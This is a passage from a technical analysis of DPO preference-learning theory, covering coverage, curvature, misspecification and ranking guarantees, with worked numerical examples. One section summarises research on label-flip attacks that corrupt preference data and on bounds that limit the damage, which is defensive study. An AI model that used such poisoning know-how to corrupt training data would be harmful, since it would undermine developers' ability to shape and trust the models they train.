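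The infinities come from an exact zero in π_ref, which a language model's softmax never produces. If C's reference probability were 10^−20 instead, the leak of 0.01 would add only about 0.4 to the KL divergence. But a second construction in the paper shows that KL(π_ref‖π) can be arbitrarily large even without zeros. One response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴ and an implied reward that is too high by n, while the implied rewards of all the others are exactly right. The average squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. At n = 20 and β = 1, the response has a reference probability of 1 in 160,000 and the average squared error is 0.0025. Yet if all the true rewards are equal, the resulting policy produces that response more than 99.9% of the time.

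Under global coverage the accuracy assumption does give a guarantee:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε_DPO).

The proof has three steps. First, a DPO policy is optimal for its own implied reward, so its shortfall is at most the average error in the implied reward difference between a response from π* and one from π_DPO. Second, this average is at most the root of the mean squared error. Third, the mean squared error on these pairs is at most C_glo² times the mean squared error on pairs from π_ref, with one factor of C_glo for each response, and taking the root leaves a single C_glo. In the example with n = 20, the theorem is correct but uninformative, because C_glo is at least 160,000 and the bound comes to thousands, while the true shortfall is about 12.

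RLHF needs only local coverage, provided its reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The optimal policy for such a reward model is π_ref reweighted by e^(r/β), so its likelihood ratio to π_ref is at most e^(2R′/β), and the reverse KL is at most 2R′/β. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability whatever its score. The shortfall is then O(C_ε √ε_reward), where ε = 2R′/β and ε_reward is the reward model's average squared error. This bound is never worse than DPO's and can be far better, but it need not be small. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the reverse KL is bounded by 20 and the likelihood ratio by about 485 million.

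So the separation rests on the bounded reward, together with a KL penalty that applies to whatever the policy actually writes. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could output arbitrarily large scores. They defend the bound by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits log[π/π_ref] in DPO. If one could discard every DPO policy whose reverse KL exceeds 2R′/β, DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF, and their method HyPO approximates this with a penalty. (They conjecture that RLHF could not manage with coverage of the optimal policy alone, a condition for which other methods have guarantees.)

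### When the unseen response is the best one

Moving probability to a response outside the data is not always a mistake. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses described by two features each: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. The policy is a softmax of a weighted sum of the features, and the reference policy is uniform. Raters compare only A and B. Suppose that the true reward is also a weighted sum, with weights 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make A the best response and reverse the result.)

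Going from A to B changes the features by (−½, ½), and so does going from B to C. So in this model the probability ratio of C to B always equals that of B to A, and comparing A with B determines both. At β = 1, the minimiser assigns probabilities of about 0.0001 to A, 0.011 to B and 0.989 to C. Raters prefer B to A 99% of the time, yet B's probability falls from a third to about one in a hundred. This policy is correct because C is the best response.

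In this model, learning that B is better than A always makes B less likely, whatever the size of the gap between their rewards. If the gap is g, B's probability is 1/(1 + e^g + e^(−g)), which is below a third for any g other than zero. A fall in the probability of both responses is therefore poor evidence of failure on its own.

If C were terrible, the labels on A and B would be the same, so the loss would be the same and the minimiser would still give C probability 0.989. The policy could be excellent or useless, depending on whether C's reward lies on the line through the rewards of A and B, which comparisons of A with B cannot test.

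Song and colleagues also simulated both situations on a small scale. The first simulation had 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and an online RL method lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses had no features in common, and pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, whose rewards could be anything.

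That last result is puzzling if the policy has a separate logit for each response. The difference between two log-probabilities is then the difference between two logits, so plain gradient descent raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. If the policy starts uniform, these changes can only increase the sum of exponentials in the softmax, so uncovered responses lose probability. The reported rise presumably comes from a detail of the simulation, such as a different starting policy or optimiser, rather than from the loss.

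### Which minimiser training reaches

The same calculation applies to Fisch and colleagues' disjoint pairs. With one logit per response, equal weight on every pair and training from the reference policy in small gradient steps, all the preferred logits rise together and all the rejected ones fall together. Every preferred response therefore gains probability throughout training, and in the limit the preferred responses share all of it. As Corollary 1 states, the minimisers include policies that put almost no probability on the preferred responses, but gradient descent doesn't reach them in this setting. Song and colleagues' constructions don't involve training either. They exhibit a policy that satisfies an accuracy condition but has a terrible score, which proves that the condition is too weak to guarantee a good policy. They show that global coverage is necessary for such a guarantee, though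 a particular run can still do well without it.

Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single training step. In an idealised update that ignores interactions between responses, a response outside the data keeps its probability. When they trained a language model for one step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of most other responses hardly changed. The exception was a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, which also became more likely.

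That exception is where the bad minimisers can come in. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update on one pair moves others, and the loss does not control where the probability goes. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) derives a formula for how fast any other response gains or loses probability. The rate depends on how closely the model's internal representations of that response align with those of the preferred and rejected ones. Two models with the same data and the same loss can therefore head for different minimisers. (Fisch and colleagues describe one simple model with shared word scores in which gradient descent does head for a degenerate policy.)

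New data can determine what the old data left undetermined. If a policy drifts towards response C and developers then collect comparisons of its new responses, C enters the data and affects the next minimiser. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the benefit for policies with linear features, exact Bradley–Terry labels and a target that the policy class can represent. Ignoring constant factors, a learner limited to pairs from the starting policy needs about κ/ε² pairs in the worst case to reduce the parameter error to ε, where κ measures how poorly that policy covers the target. DPO needs about κ log(1/ε) pairs if each round uses a new batch from the latest policy. At ε = 0.01, that is about 5κ pairs instead of 10,000κ.

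Their method keeps the original reference policy in every round. Chen and colleagues show that if each round's policy instead becomes the next round's reference, and preferences follow a strict and sufficiently regular ranking, the probability of the top response tends to 1 over successive rounds. This collapse occurs even though each round's loss has a unique minimiser.

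## The guarantee that rests on curvature

Even when a loss has a unique minimiser, a training run ends at best with a policy whose loss is slightly higher. Agarwal and colleagues bound how far such a policy can be from a desirable one. Their Theorem 3.6 compares a policy π with a benchmark policy π*, and assumes that π's population loss exceeds that of π* by at most ε. With the constants that the paper's lemmas produce, the conclusion is

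E_x[KL(π*(·|x)‖π(·|x))] ≤ 3√(Cε/c_μ) + (e^R/2)(Cε/c_μ).

Here C measures coverage, c_μ is the curvature of the loss, and R bounds the log-ratio gap. (The theorem as printed has no C in its first term, although one follows from the lemmas.) If C, c_μ and R stay fixed, the bound goes to zero as ε does.

This KL divergence averages over the benchmark's responses, so it is large when π gives little probability to what π* would write. A small value therefore rules out a collapse. For example, if the divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that π cannot give any set of responses a probability more than 10 percentage points higher than π* does.

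### What the theorem assumes

Every policy in the class must satisfy |log π(y|x)| ≤ R/4 for every prompt and response, and so must the base μ. The gap z adds and subtracts four such terms, so it lies between −R and R. Taken literally, the bound on log-probabilities makes R large for a language model. With 10^235 possible responses, at least one has probability 10^−235 or less, so R is at least 2,160. A smaller R is enough for the proof, which uses only the gaps and the amount by which π's log-probabilities exceed those of π*.

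Realisability requires a single policy π* in the class to be optimal for every pair of responses at once:

z_π*(x, y, y′) = argmin over v in [−R, R] of E[ℓ(ωv) | x, y, y′],

where ω is 1 if the rater prefers y and −1 if the rater prefers y′. Gaps add up, so A's gap over C is its gap over B plus B's gap over C, and the preferences have to add up in a matching way. For the logistic loss the log-odds must add, as the Bradley–Terry model says they do. For the squared loss the winning probabilities themselves must add. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A would have to beat C 110% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind the squared loss is the less realistic one.

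Realisability can fail even for the logistic loss when raters are unanimous. If everyone ranks A above B and B above C, the best gap within [−R, R] is R for all three pairs. But gaps add, so gaps of R between A and B and between B and C would make the gap between A and C 2R. Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version in which π* may fall short of the best loss on each pair by up to ε′. Apart from constants, this version replaces ε with ε + 2ε′, so the misfit adds a term to the bound that more data cannot reduce.

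The loss must also be proper, which means that the value of v minimising pℓ(v) + (1 − p)ℓ(−v) depends only on the winning probability p and the choice of loss. This minimiser is log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and 2p − 1 for the squared loss (v − 1)². Properness makes π* a meaningful benchmark. With the logistic loss, Bradley–Terry preferences and μ = π_ref, π* is the KL-regularised optimum of RLHF. With μ = 1, it is proportional to e^(r/β) and does not depend on the reference policy. Minimisers of these offline losses cannot in general reach the more ambitious benchmark of a policy that no other policy can beat in a head-to-head comparison.

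To state the coverage assumption, let δ(x, y) be log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x), minus the average of that difference over the data's responses to x. The assumption is that

E_{y∼π*}[δ²] ≤ C · E_{y∼data}[δ²].

This excludes the earlier example in which a policy put 0.99 on an unseen response. That policy has zero error on the data but a large error on the benchmark's responses, so no finite C works.

Finally, the curvature assumption sets a minimum rate at which the loss rises away from π*:

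L(π) − L(π*) ≥ (slope term) + (c_μ/2) E[(z_π − z_π*)²].

The slope term is the slope of the loss at π* times the change in z. It cannot be negative because π* is optimal for every pair.

### The proof

Suppose the excess loss is at most ε. By the curvature assumption, the average of (z_π − z_π*)² over the data is then at most 2ε/c_μ. The base μ cancels from this difference, which leaves δ(x, y) − δ(x, y′). The two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average of the squared difference is twice the average of δ², and

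E_data[δ²] ≤ ε/c_μ.

The paper treats the two averages as equal and so is off by a factor of two. Coverage then extends the bound to the benchmark's own responses, where the average of δ² is at most Cε/c_μ.

A small squared error in centred log-probabilities is not yet a small KL divergence, because centring has removed a constant for each prompt. The requirement that both policies' probabilities sum to one restores it, and gives the identity

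KL(π*‖π) = log E_π*[e^δ] − E_π*[δ].

Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts separately, and each part contributes a multiple of √(Cε/c_μ). The logarithm also contributes the term with e^R, because e^t ≤ 1 + t + e^R t²/2 whenever t ≤ R.

One gets a better result by keeping the two parts together. Since log(1 + t) ≤ t, the logarithm is at most E_π*[δ] + (e^R/2)E_π*[δ²]. The first of these terms cancels against −E_π*[δ], so

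KL(π*‖π) ≤ (e^R/2)(Cε/c_μ),

and the square-root term was unnecessary.

The exponential factor is harder to remove. Suppose that π* gives some response a probability of e^−20, about two in a billion, and that π multiplies its odds by e^20, which raises its probability to one half. The average squared error on the benchmark's responses is 400e^−20, or about 0.0000008, yet the KL divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average can be tiny even when the error on a rare response is huge, so any proof that starts from the average squared error must include a factor that grows roughly like e^R.

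The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues is also consistent with the result of Song and colleagues that DPO needs global coverage. Agarwal and colleagues use C to assume coverage of only one policy, π*, but their assumption about R implies a form of global coverage, because if all log-probabilities lie within R/4 of zero, no likelihood ratio can exceed e^(R/2).

### How fast the logistic loss flattens

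Differentiating DPO's loss on one pair twice with respect to the gap h gives

ℓ″(h) = β²σ(βh)σ(−βh).

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for the curvature in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*. The curvature is largest at h = 0, where it equals β²/4. For large gaps, σ(βh) is close to 1 and σ(−βh) is close to e^(−βh), so the curvature is about β²e^(−βh). At β = 0.1, it then falls by a factor of ten each time the gap grows by about 23.

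| Gap h | Logistic loss, β = 1 | Logistic loss, β = 0.1 | Squared loss, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0020 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 1 × 10^−11 | 0.00070 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^−22 | 0.000066 | 0.5 |
| 73.2 | 2 × 10^−32 | 0.0000066 | 0.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues averaged the gap over the last training batch of their DPO run, which gave 73.2, and evaluated the curvature at that average. At β = 0.1 the margin is 7.32, so the curvature is σ(7.32)σ(−7.32) ≈ 0.00066, matching the value they report. For the squared loss (βz − 1)², they report an average gap of 4.7 and a curvature of 2.0.

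Both reported curvatures are second derivatives with respect to the margin βh. The theorem requires them with respect to h, so each must be multiplied by β². The logistic loss's curvature becomes 0.0000066, and the squared loss's becomes 0.5 at β = 0.5, the setting for which the paper shows results. The squared loss's curvature is then about 76,000 times the logistic loss's, up from about 3,000 times.

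(The squared loss's average gap is puzzling. At β = 0.5 the loss aims for a gap of 2, and an average gap of 4.7 implies a loss of at least 1.8, which is worse than the 1.0 at the start of training. The figure would make sense for β = 0.1, where the target is 10, and in that case the curvature per unit of h would be 0.02.)

### Does flattening explain the collapse?

Agarwal and colleagues link the collapse to the theorem's constants in Remark 3.10. DPO's c_μ shrinks exponentially as R grows, and R can grow quickly in practice without a regularising term to control the likelihood ratios. The published version adds that such theorems typically have this kind of exponential dependence.

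The arithmetic supports them, in that the bound is useless at the end of their DPO run. With C = 1, the best possible case for data that resemble the benchmark's responses, the tighter form of the bound guarantees a KL divergence below 1 only if the excess loss ε is below about 0.009 for the squared loss, or below 2 × 10^−37 for the logistic loss.

Curvature contributes only the factor of 76,000 to that difference, while e^R contributes a factor of about 6 × 10^29. If the squared loss kept its curvature of 0.5 but its gaps reached 73.2, the guarantee would require an excess loss below 2 × 10^−32, which is just as unattainable. So the squared loss has the better guarantee mainly because it has a finite target and its gaps stay small. Curvature matters more for its indirect effect, since a loss that keeps curving upwards beyond its target pulls large gaps back.

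The theorem also uses a different constant from the one in the paper's table. Its curvature assumption is about how fast the population loss rises away from π*, but the table gives the curvature at the policy where training ended. The two can differ greatly when raters disagree. Suppose that a fifth of raters would reverse a given label, so the best margin is log 4 ≈ 1.39. At a margin of 7.32, the population loss is 1.46, compared with a minimum of 0.50. This rise of 0.96 over a distance of 5.9 corresponds to an effective curvature of 0.055, about 80 times the reported 0.00066. As the margin m grows, the effective curvature falls only like 1/m, not exponentially, because the dissenting fifth of labels adds a loss that rises in proportion to m.

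On such a pair, then, the theorem isn't weak so much as inapplicable. A policy with a margin of 7.32 has a higher population loss than the untrained reference policy, whose loss is 0.69, so it is nowhere near a minimiser. Its training loss may still be close to zero if the dataset contains only one label for the pair. That is ordinary overfitting, and Remark 3.10 doesn't mention it. The remark's explanation fits pairs on which raters nearly all agree. There the population loss really is flat at large margins, and a policy can be a near-minimiser and still be extreme. (In the approximate version of the theorem the exponential decay matters for every pair, because that version requires curvature at every gap in [−R, R], not only around π*.)

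The reported figures are also averages, whereas R is supposed to be a bound. If half the pairs had a gap of 20 and half a gap of 126.4, the average gap would still be 73.2, but the curvature per unit of margin would average about 0.05 and fall as low as about 0.000003. The value of 0.00066, calculated at the average gap, is therefore only a rough indication of how flat the loss had become.

The second half of the remark, on missing regularisation, needs qualifying. Agarwal and colleagues report in their appendix that their runs included a KL penalty towards the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.005. DPO's gaps still averaged 73, so the most one can say is that a penalty of this strength wasn't enough.

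More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the gaps are bounded and gives no reason why they should be. For any fixed R, it covers only policies whose gaps stay within [−R, R], so it does not apply to the runaway case or show that training avoids it. Other guarantees also exclude this case by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more cautious version of DPO, assuming that all the relevant log-ratios are finite and that some policy attains the minimum of the training loss. When each pair is labelled only once, a flexible model can have finite log-ratios at every step of training even though no policy attains the minimum.

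A useless upper bound also doesn't predict a bad policy, since a bound of 10^30 on the KL divergence is compatible with both an excellent policy and a collapsed one. Agarwal and colleagues write that the growth of the bound during training confirms their theory, but it only removes the contradiction between the theorem and the experiments. An explanation of the collapse would also have to show where the probability goes when both responses lose it, and the loss's second derivative contains no information about that.

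### Curvature in the weights

So far curvature has meant the second derivative with respect to the gap, which is all that the theorem uses. It takes a policy with a small excess loss as given. Whether training finds such a policy, and stays near it, depends on curvature with respect to the network's weights. For one pair with margin m = βh, the matrix of second derivatives of DPO's loss is

βσ(−m)[βσ(m)∇h∇hᵀ − ∇²h],

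where ∇h is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights and ∇²h is its matrix of second derivatives.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse log-linear policies, for which h is a linear function of the weights and ∇²h is zero. Within a distance D of the reference policy's weights, they show that the curvature is at least

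β² · c(D) · λ_min.

Here c(D) is the smallest value of σ(m)σ(−m) that any pair can reach in that region, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ, where v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. If no feature vector is longer than 1, moving the weights by D changes a margin by at most 2βD. At β = 1 and D = 5, the margin can reach 10 and c(D) can be as low as 0.000045. c(D) is positive for every finite D but approaches zero as D grows, so DPO's loss is not guaranteed to be strongly convex (curved by at least some fixed amount in every direction) outside a bounded region.

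The other factor, λ_min, is zero if some change in the weights leaves every pair's gap unchanged. Yang and colleagues avoid this by considering only the directions in which training moves the weights. The squared loss also has zero curvature along the excluded directions, so choosing a loss with better curvature doesn't help. Moving the weights in those directions can still change the probabilities of responses outside the data, which is the weight-space version of underdetermination.

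The guarantee that a few corrupted labels can do only limited damage depends on curvature. Suppose that corruption changes the gradient by at most B at every point. If the curvature is at least κ throughout the region, the clean and corrupted runs stay within B/κ of each other, however long they last. Without this lower bound on curvature, the distance can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The proof is an example with a flat loss, where a constant error in the gradient pushes one run steadily away from the other.

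Since κ may be tiny, they also study a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ stands for the weights. It adds λ to the curvature everywhere. It also pulls the weights away from where ordinary DPO would take them, which adds up to λD to the gradient error. The distance from the clean, unpenalised run is then at most

(B + λD)/(κ + λ).

This is a weighted average of B/κ and D, so increasing λ moves the bound from B/κ towards D. If B/κ is less than D, the penalty makes the guarantee worse. If B/κ is greater than D, the penalty lowers the bound, but never below D. Two runs that both stay within D of the starting point can't be more than 2D apart anyway.

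Their experiments show the trade-off. They trained log-linear policies on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, let an attacker flip some of the labels, and measured the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a penalty of λ = 0.001 reduced the divergence from 0.110 to 0.043. With 5% flipped, the same penalty increased the divergence from 0.015 to 0.030. These figures measure closeness to clean DPO, so they don't show whether the penalty made the policy better.

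For the question of runaway gaps, the penalty has a more direct use than adding curvature. DPO's loss is log 2 at the reference policy and never negative, so at the minimum of the penalised loss (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² is at most log 2, which gives

‖θ − θ_ref‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ).

Here the bound on the weights follows from the loss instead of being assumed, but it can be loose. At λ = 0.001 the distance may be as large as 37, which allows a gap of 74 for features of length at most 1.

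For a neural network the term with ∇²h returns. Wu and colleagues show that the curvature in the weights is then at least

β²sν − βH,

where s is the smallest σ(m)σ(−m) in the region, ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ∇h∇hᵀ, and H bounds the size of ∇²h. (Their h is an average over the words of each response, but the calculation is the same.) The bound is positive only if H < βsν. At β = 0.1, with margins of up to 7.32, H would have to be less than 0.000066ν, so the network would have to be almost exactly linear over the whole region.

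The condition fails for the summarisation model of Agarwal and colleagues, whatever H is. The model has 770 million weights, but training uses at most 640,000 different pairs (20,000 steps of 32 pairs each). An average of 640,000 matrices of the form ∇h∇hᵀ has an eigenvalue of zero in most directions in weight space, so ν = 0 over the training pairs.

Training may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is also too strict for well-ranked pairs, because Wu and colleagues bound the slope of the loss by β. The actual slope is βσ(−m), which shrinks as quickly as the curvature does. In the exact formula for one pair, σ(−m) multiplies both terms, so at large margins the flattening of the loss slows movement in every direction. Whether the loss curves up or down in a given direction depends on the network.

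The squared loss isn't convex in a network's weights either. Its second-derivative matrix for one pair is 2β²∇h∇hᵀ + 2β(βh − 1)∇²h, and the second term can be negative in some directions unless the pair is exactly at its target. The curvature of 2.0 in the paper's table is with respect to the gap, so any guarantee built on it applies to the gap, not to the weights. Yang and colleagues also warn that their results don't carry over directly to nonlinear policies.

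### Early stopping as a bound on R

Without a penalty, the gaps stay finite only because training stops. Yang and colleagues justify their bounded region partly on the grounds that training starts at the reference policy and lasts for a limited time. Agarwal and colleagues similarly treat a short run as a smaller policy class.

In the log-linear case, the number of steps limits how large any gap can grow. Each pair's gradient has length at most 2β, so T steps of size η move the weights by at most 2βηT, and no gap exceeds 4βηT. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 4 after 1,000 steps and 40 after 10,000. The gaps actually grow more slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the margins widen.

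The theorem's guarantee weakens over a long run, even when the gap grows slowly. On a pair labelled once, the remaining loss at a large margin m is about e^(−m), and the curvature per unit of gap is about β²e^(−m). Their ratio, which takes the place of ε/c_μ in the bound, settles at 1/β². Further training lowers the loss and the curvature at the same rate, so the estimated error stays about the same while e^R keeps rising. In the earlier model with two responses and one logit each, the gap h grows like (log t)/β, so doubling the training time eventually multiplies e^h by 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

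Stopping too soon is also a problem, because the theorem requires the restricted class to contain π*. At β = 0.1, π* has a gap of 4.1 on a pair where raters split 60 to 40 and 22 on a pair where they split 90 to 10. If each pair has one label and its own parameters, the trained policy's gap grows at the same speed on both, so no single stopping time suits both pairs.

At a small β, the guarantee is of little use even if training stops at the right time. Suppose every pair splits 80 to 20, coverage is perfect, training stops with R equal to the gap of π*, and the loss is as curved throughout the class as it is at π*. The last assumption favours the guarantee. At β = 1, an excess loss of 0.08 is then enough to keep the KL divergence below 1. At β = 0.1, R is ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times smaller, so the excess loss has to be below 3 × 10^−9. The statistical error shrinks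 only like 1/√n in the number of pairs. Even if it were exactly 1/√n, meeting that bound would take about 10^17 labelled pairs, compared with about 160 at β = 1. Yet DPO worked best at β = 0.1 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

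## Theory: when the minimiser exists but is the wrong policy

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee measures a policy's distance from a benchmark, and relies on realisability to ensure that the benchmark is good. Without realisability, a policy can exactly minimise DPO's population loss, with finite gaps and unlimited data, and still produce worse responses than the reference policy.

### Preferences that no reward fits

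DPO's margins are differences between scores, so they sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues measure how far the raters' own log-odds break this rule. Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that raters prefer A to B. The curl of a triangle is

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A),

and the triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl when the three responses are independent draws from the data's distribution. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

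Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each log-odds term is log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the curl is 6.6. If majorities of raters instead rank A above B above C, and the higher-ranked response wins 70% of the time in every pair, including A against C, the curl is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. These preferences have no cycle, but given the other two win rates, the Bradley–Terry model would need A to beat C 84% of the time.

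In the cycle, as in the earlier loop of single wins, DPO's best fit gives all three responses the same score, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison. Fitting each margin separately would lower the loss to 0.33. In the ordered case, the best scores for A, B and C are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. These scores imply that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 76% of the time. The ranking is correct, and the loss is only about 0.008 above the lowest possible.

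For any class of scores, Wills and colleagues bound the smallest achievable excess loss by

(1/8) × (squared approximation error of the class) + I/24.

The approximation error is the distance from the class to the best unrestricted scores. Even those scores miss the true log-odds by a mean squared error of I/3, and because the logistic loss never has a curvature above ¼, a squared error of e costs at most e/8. There is also a lower bound of δ²I/6, which applies if all true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the data draw uniformly from the three responses in the cycle, I is about 9.7. The bounds then put the excess loss between about 0.016 and 0.40, and the true value is 0.25. (A third of the draws pair a response with itself and add nothing.)

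A larger model reduces the approximation error but not the term I/24, which depends on the raters. The theory doesn't yet give an estimate for a real dataset. With one labelled pair per prompt, the data contain no triangles, and a flexible model can bring the training loss close to zero whatever the curl is. The theory also assumes finite log-odds, which excludes the unanimous preferences that make gaps grow without bound.

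### A policy class that cannot express the reward

Preferences can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still come from a reward that no policy in the class implies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the problem geometrically. Picture each possible reward function as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of prompt and response. The rewards that the model's policies can imply form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Minimising DPO's population loss selects the point r on the surface that minimises

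Σ n(y, y′) KL(p*(y, y′)‖p_r(y, y′)),

where p* and p_r are the true and predicted preference probabilities and n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons of that pair. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise the counts decide which point is closest.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If β = 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, with A winning 73% of them, the loss is lowest near θ = 1, where A has a probability of 67%, B 9% and C 24%. B is the best response, but its probability has fallen from a third to 9%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.85.

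The failure depends on one pair being compared much more often than the others. With equal counts for the three pairs, the minimiser is at θ ≈ −0.43 and gives B a probability of 48%. The reversal begins when comparisons of A with C are about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each other pair. RLHF with the true reward would choose θ ≈ −1 regardless of the counts, because it averages the reward over the policy's own responses.

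No policy in this example can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO still doesn't apply, because it also assumes that the policy's implied reward is accurate, which isn't true of any policy in this class.

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ(y) to the implied reward of each response in the data. Left free, these numbers could explain all the labels and the policy would never need to move. AuxDPO therefore requires

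E[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0,

averaged over the reference policy's responses. Any δ that satisfies this leaves RLHF's best small step away from the reference policy unchanged. In the example it forces A and B to have the same δ. Values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, together with θ = −½, then reproduce the true rewards exactly, so the counts no longer matter as long as raters sometimes compare A with B. RLHF would go about twice as far, to θ ≈ −1. The discrepancy arises because the theory is exact only in the limit of large β, where the policy hardly leaves the reference. Developers often use β = 0.1.

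It is less clear that language models are misspecified in this way on their training data. The surface has far fewer dimensions than the space because the space has an axis for every possible text. But a dataset of n pairs involves only 2n responses, and a model with more parameters than that may be able to fit all of them. The misfit would then show up in how the model generalises, not in its training loss. If the gradients ∇log π_ref at those responses are linearly independent, the sampled version of the constraint forces every δ to be zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty, so δ can still be non-zero.

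AuxDPO still did well in the paper's experiments. After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either. Part of the gain may come from regularisation, because with the extra variables the policy doesn't have to fit every label.

### What a low loss guarantees about ranking

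If the minimiser can be wrong about rewards, one might settle for getting the direction of each preference right. Wills and colleagues call their measure of this contextual preference accuracy: how often the policy raises the preferred response's relative probability, with half credit for an unchanged ratio. If P* is the best possible accuracy and L* the lowest possible loss, their bound is

P* − P(π) ≤ √2 · √(L(π) − L*).

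The proof takes one pair at a time. If raters prefer a response with probability p and the policy predicts q, the excess loss is KL(p‖q), so by Pinsker's inequality |p − q| is at most √(KL/2). If the policy gets the direction wrong, q is on the other side of ½ from p, and accuracy falls by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. Averaging over pairs gives the result. The proof needs no lower bound on curvature because it works with probabilities rather than margins.

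L* is the lowest loss of any predictor, including those that no set of scores can match. In the 90% cycle, DPO's minimiser leaves every ratio unchanged and has an accuracy of 50%, while an unrestricted predictor can reach 90%. Scores that rank A above B above C get two of the three pairs right, for an accuracy of 63%. So even among policies with scores, the one with the lowest loss need not have the highest accuracy.

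Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, instead measure excess loss against the best model in the class. They assume that the class can rank any given pair of responses either way and includes a model that scores all responses equally. They also assume that for every ε > 0, there is a pair of responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by ε or more. Near-synonyms are likely examples. Under these assumptions, they prove that any bound on ranking error in terms of excess loss that holds for every data distribution must allow an error of 100% even when the excess loss is zero.

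The proof puts all the data on one such pair, with unanimous raters. If ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the best model's loss is about 0.6926 and the equal-scores model's is 0.6931. The equal-scores model's excess loss is only 0.0005, but its tie counts as an error, while the best model ranks the pair correctly. This doesn't contradict Wills and colleagues, who measure excess loss from L*. A unanimous pair has L* = 0, so the excess is 0.69 and the inequality guarantees nothing.

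Mohri and Zhong describe their assumptions as typical of neural networks. The assumptions can hold when the size of the scores is limited, but not when the model can scale up its logits indefinitely, because scaling turns even a tiny separation into a large one. The paper's positive result relies on such scaling. It concerns a finite dataset with consistent labels that some model ranks perfectly, where a loss near zero implies perfect ranking. Each misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/n over n pairs means every pair is ranked correctly. For a policy, though, getting correct rankings this way involves the same endless growth of gaps that makes its probabilities extreme.

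Their remedy is to shift the loss by a target margin γ, much as SimPO does, so that a pair with margin m has a loss of log(1 + e^(γ − m)). At γ = 5, a misranked pair has a loss of at least 5.0 instead of 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 then limits ranking errors to 2%, compared with 14% for the unshifted loss. But a pair must now have a margin of 7.3, rather than 2.3, to reach a loss of 0.1.

The shifted guarantee also contains a term called the margin approximation gap, which is the best achievable shifted loss divided by log(1 + e^γ), minus the lowest possible ranking error. For the near-synonyms above with γ = 1, this term is about 0.999, so the bound is still uninformative. Requiring every pair of scores to differ by at least γ restores a useful bound. But Mohri and Zhong point out that a continuous network can't meet this requirement if its preference between two responses ever reverses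 as the prompt varies, because the score difference has to pass through zero.

The shift also changes the loss's minimiser. When raters split 80 to 20, the margin that minimises the loss rises from 1.4 without the shift to 6.1 at γ = 5. At β = 0.1, this raises the log-ratio gap from 14 to 61, which a developer worried about extreme likelihood ratios would not want.

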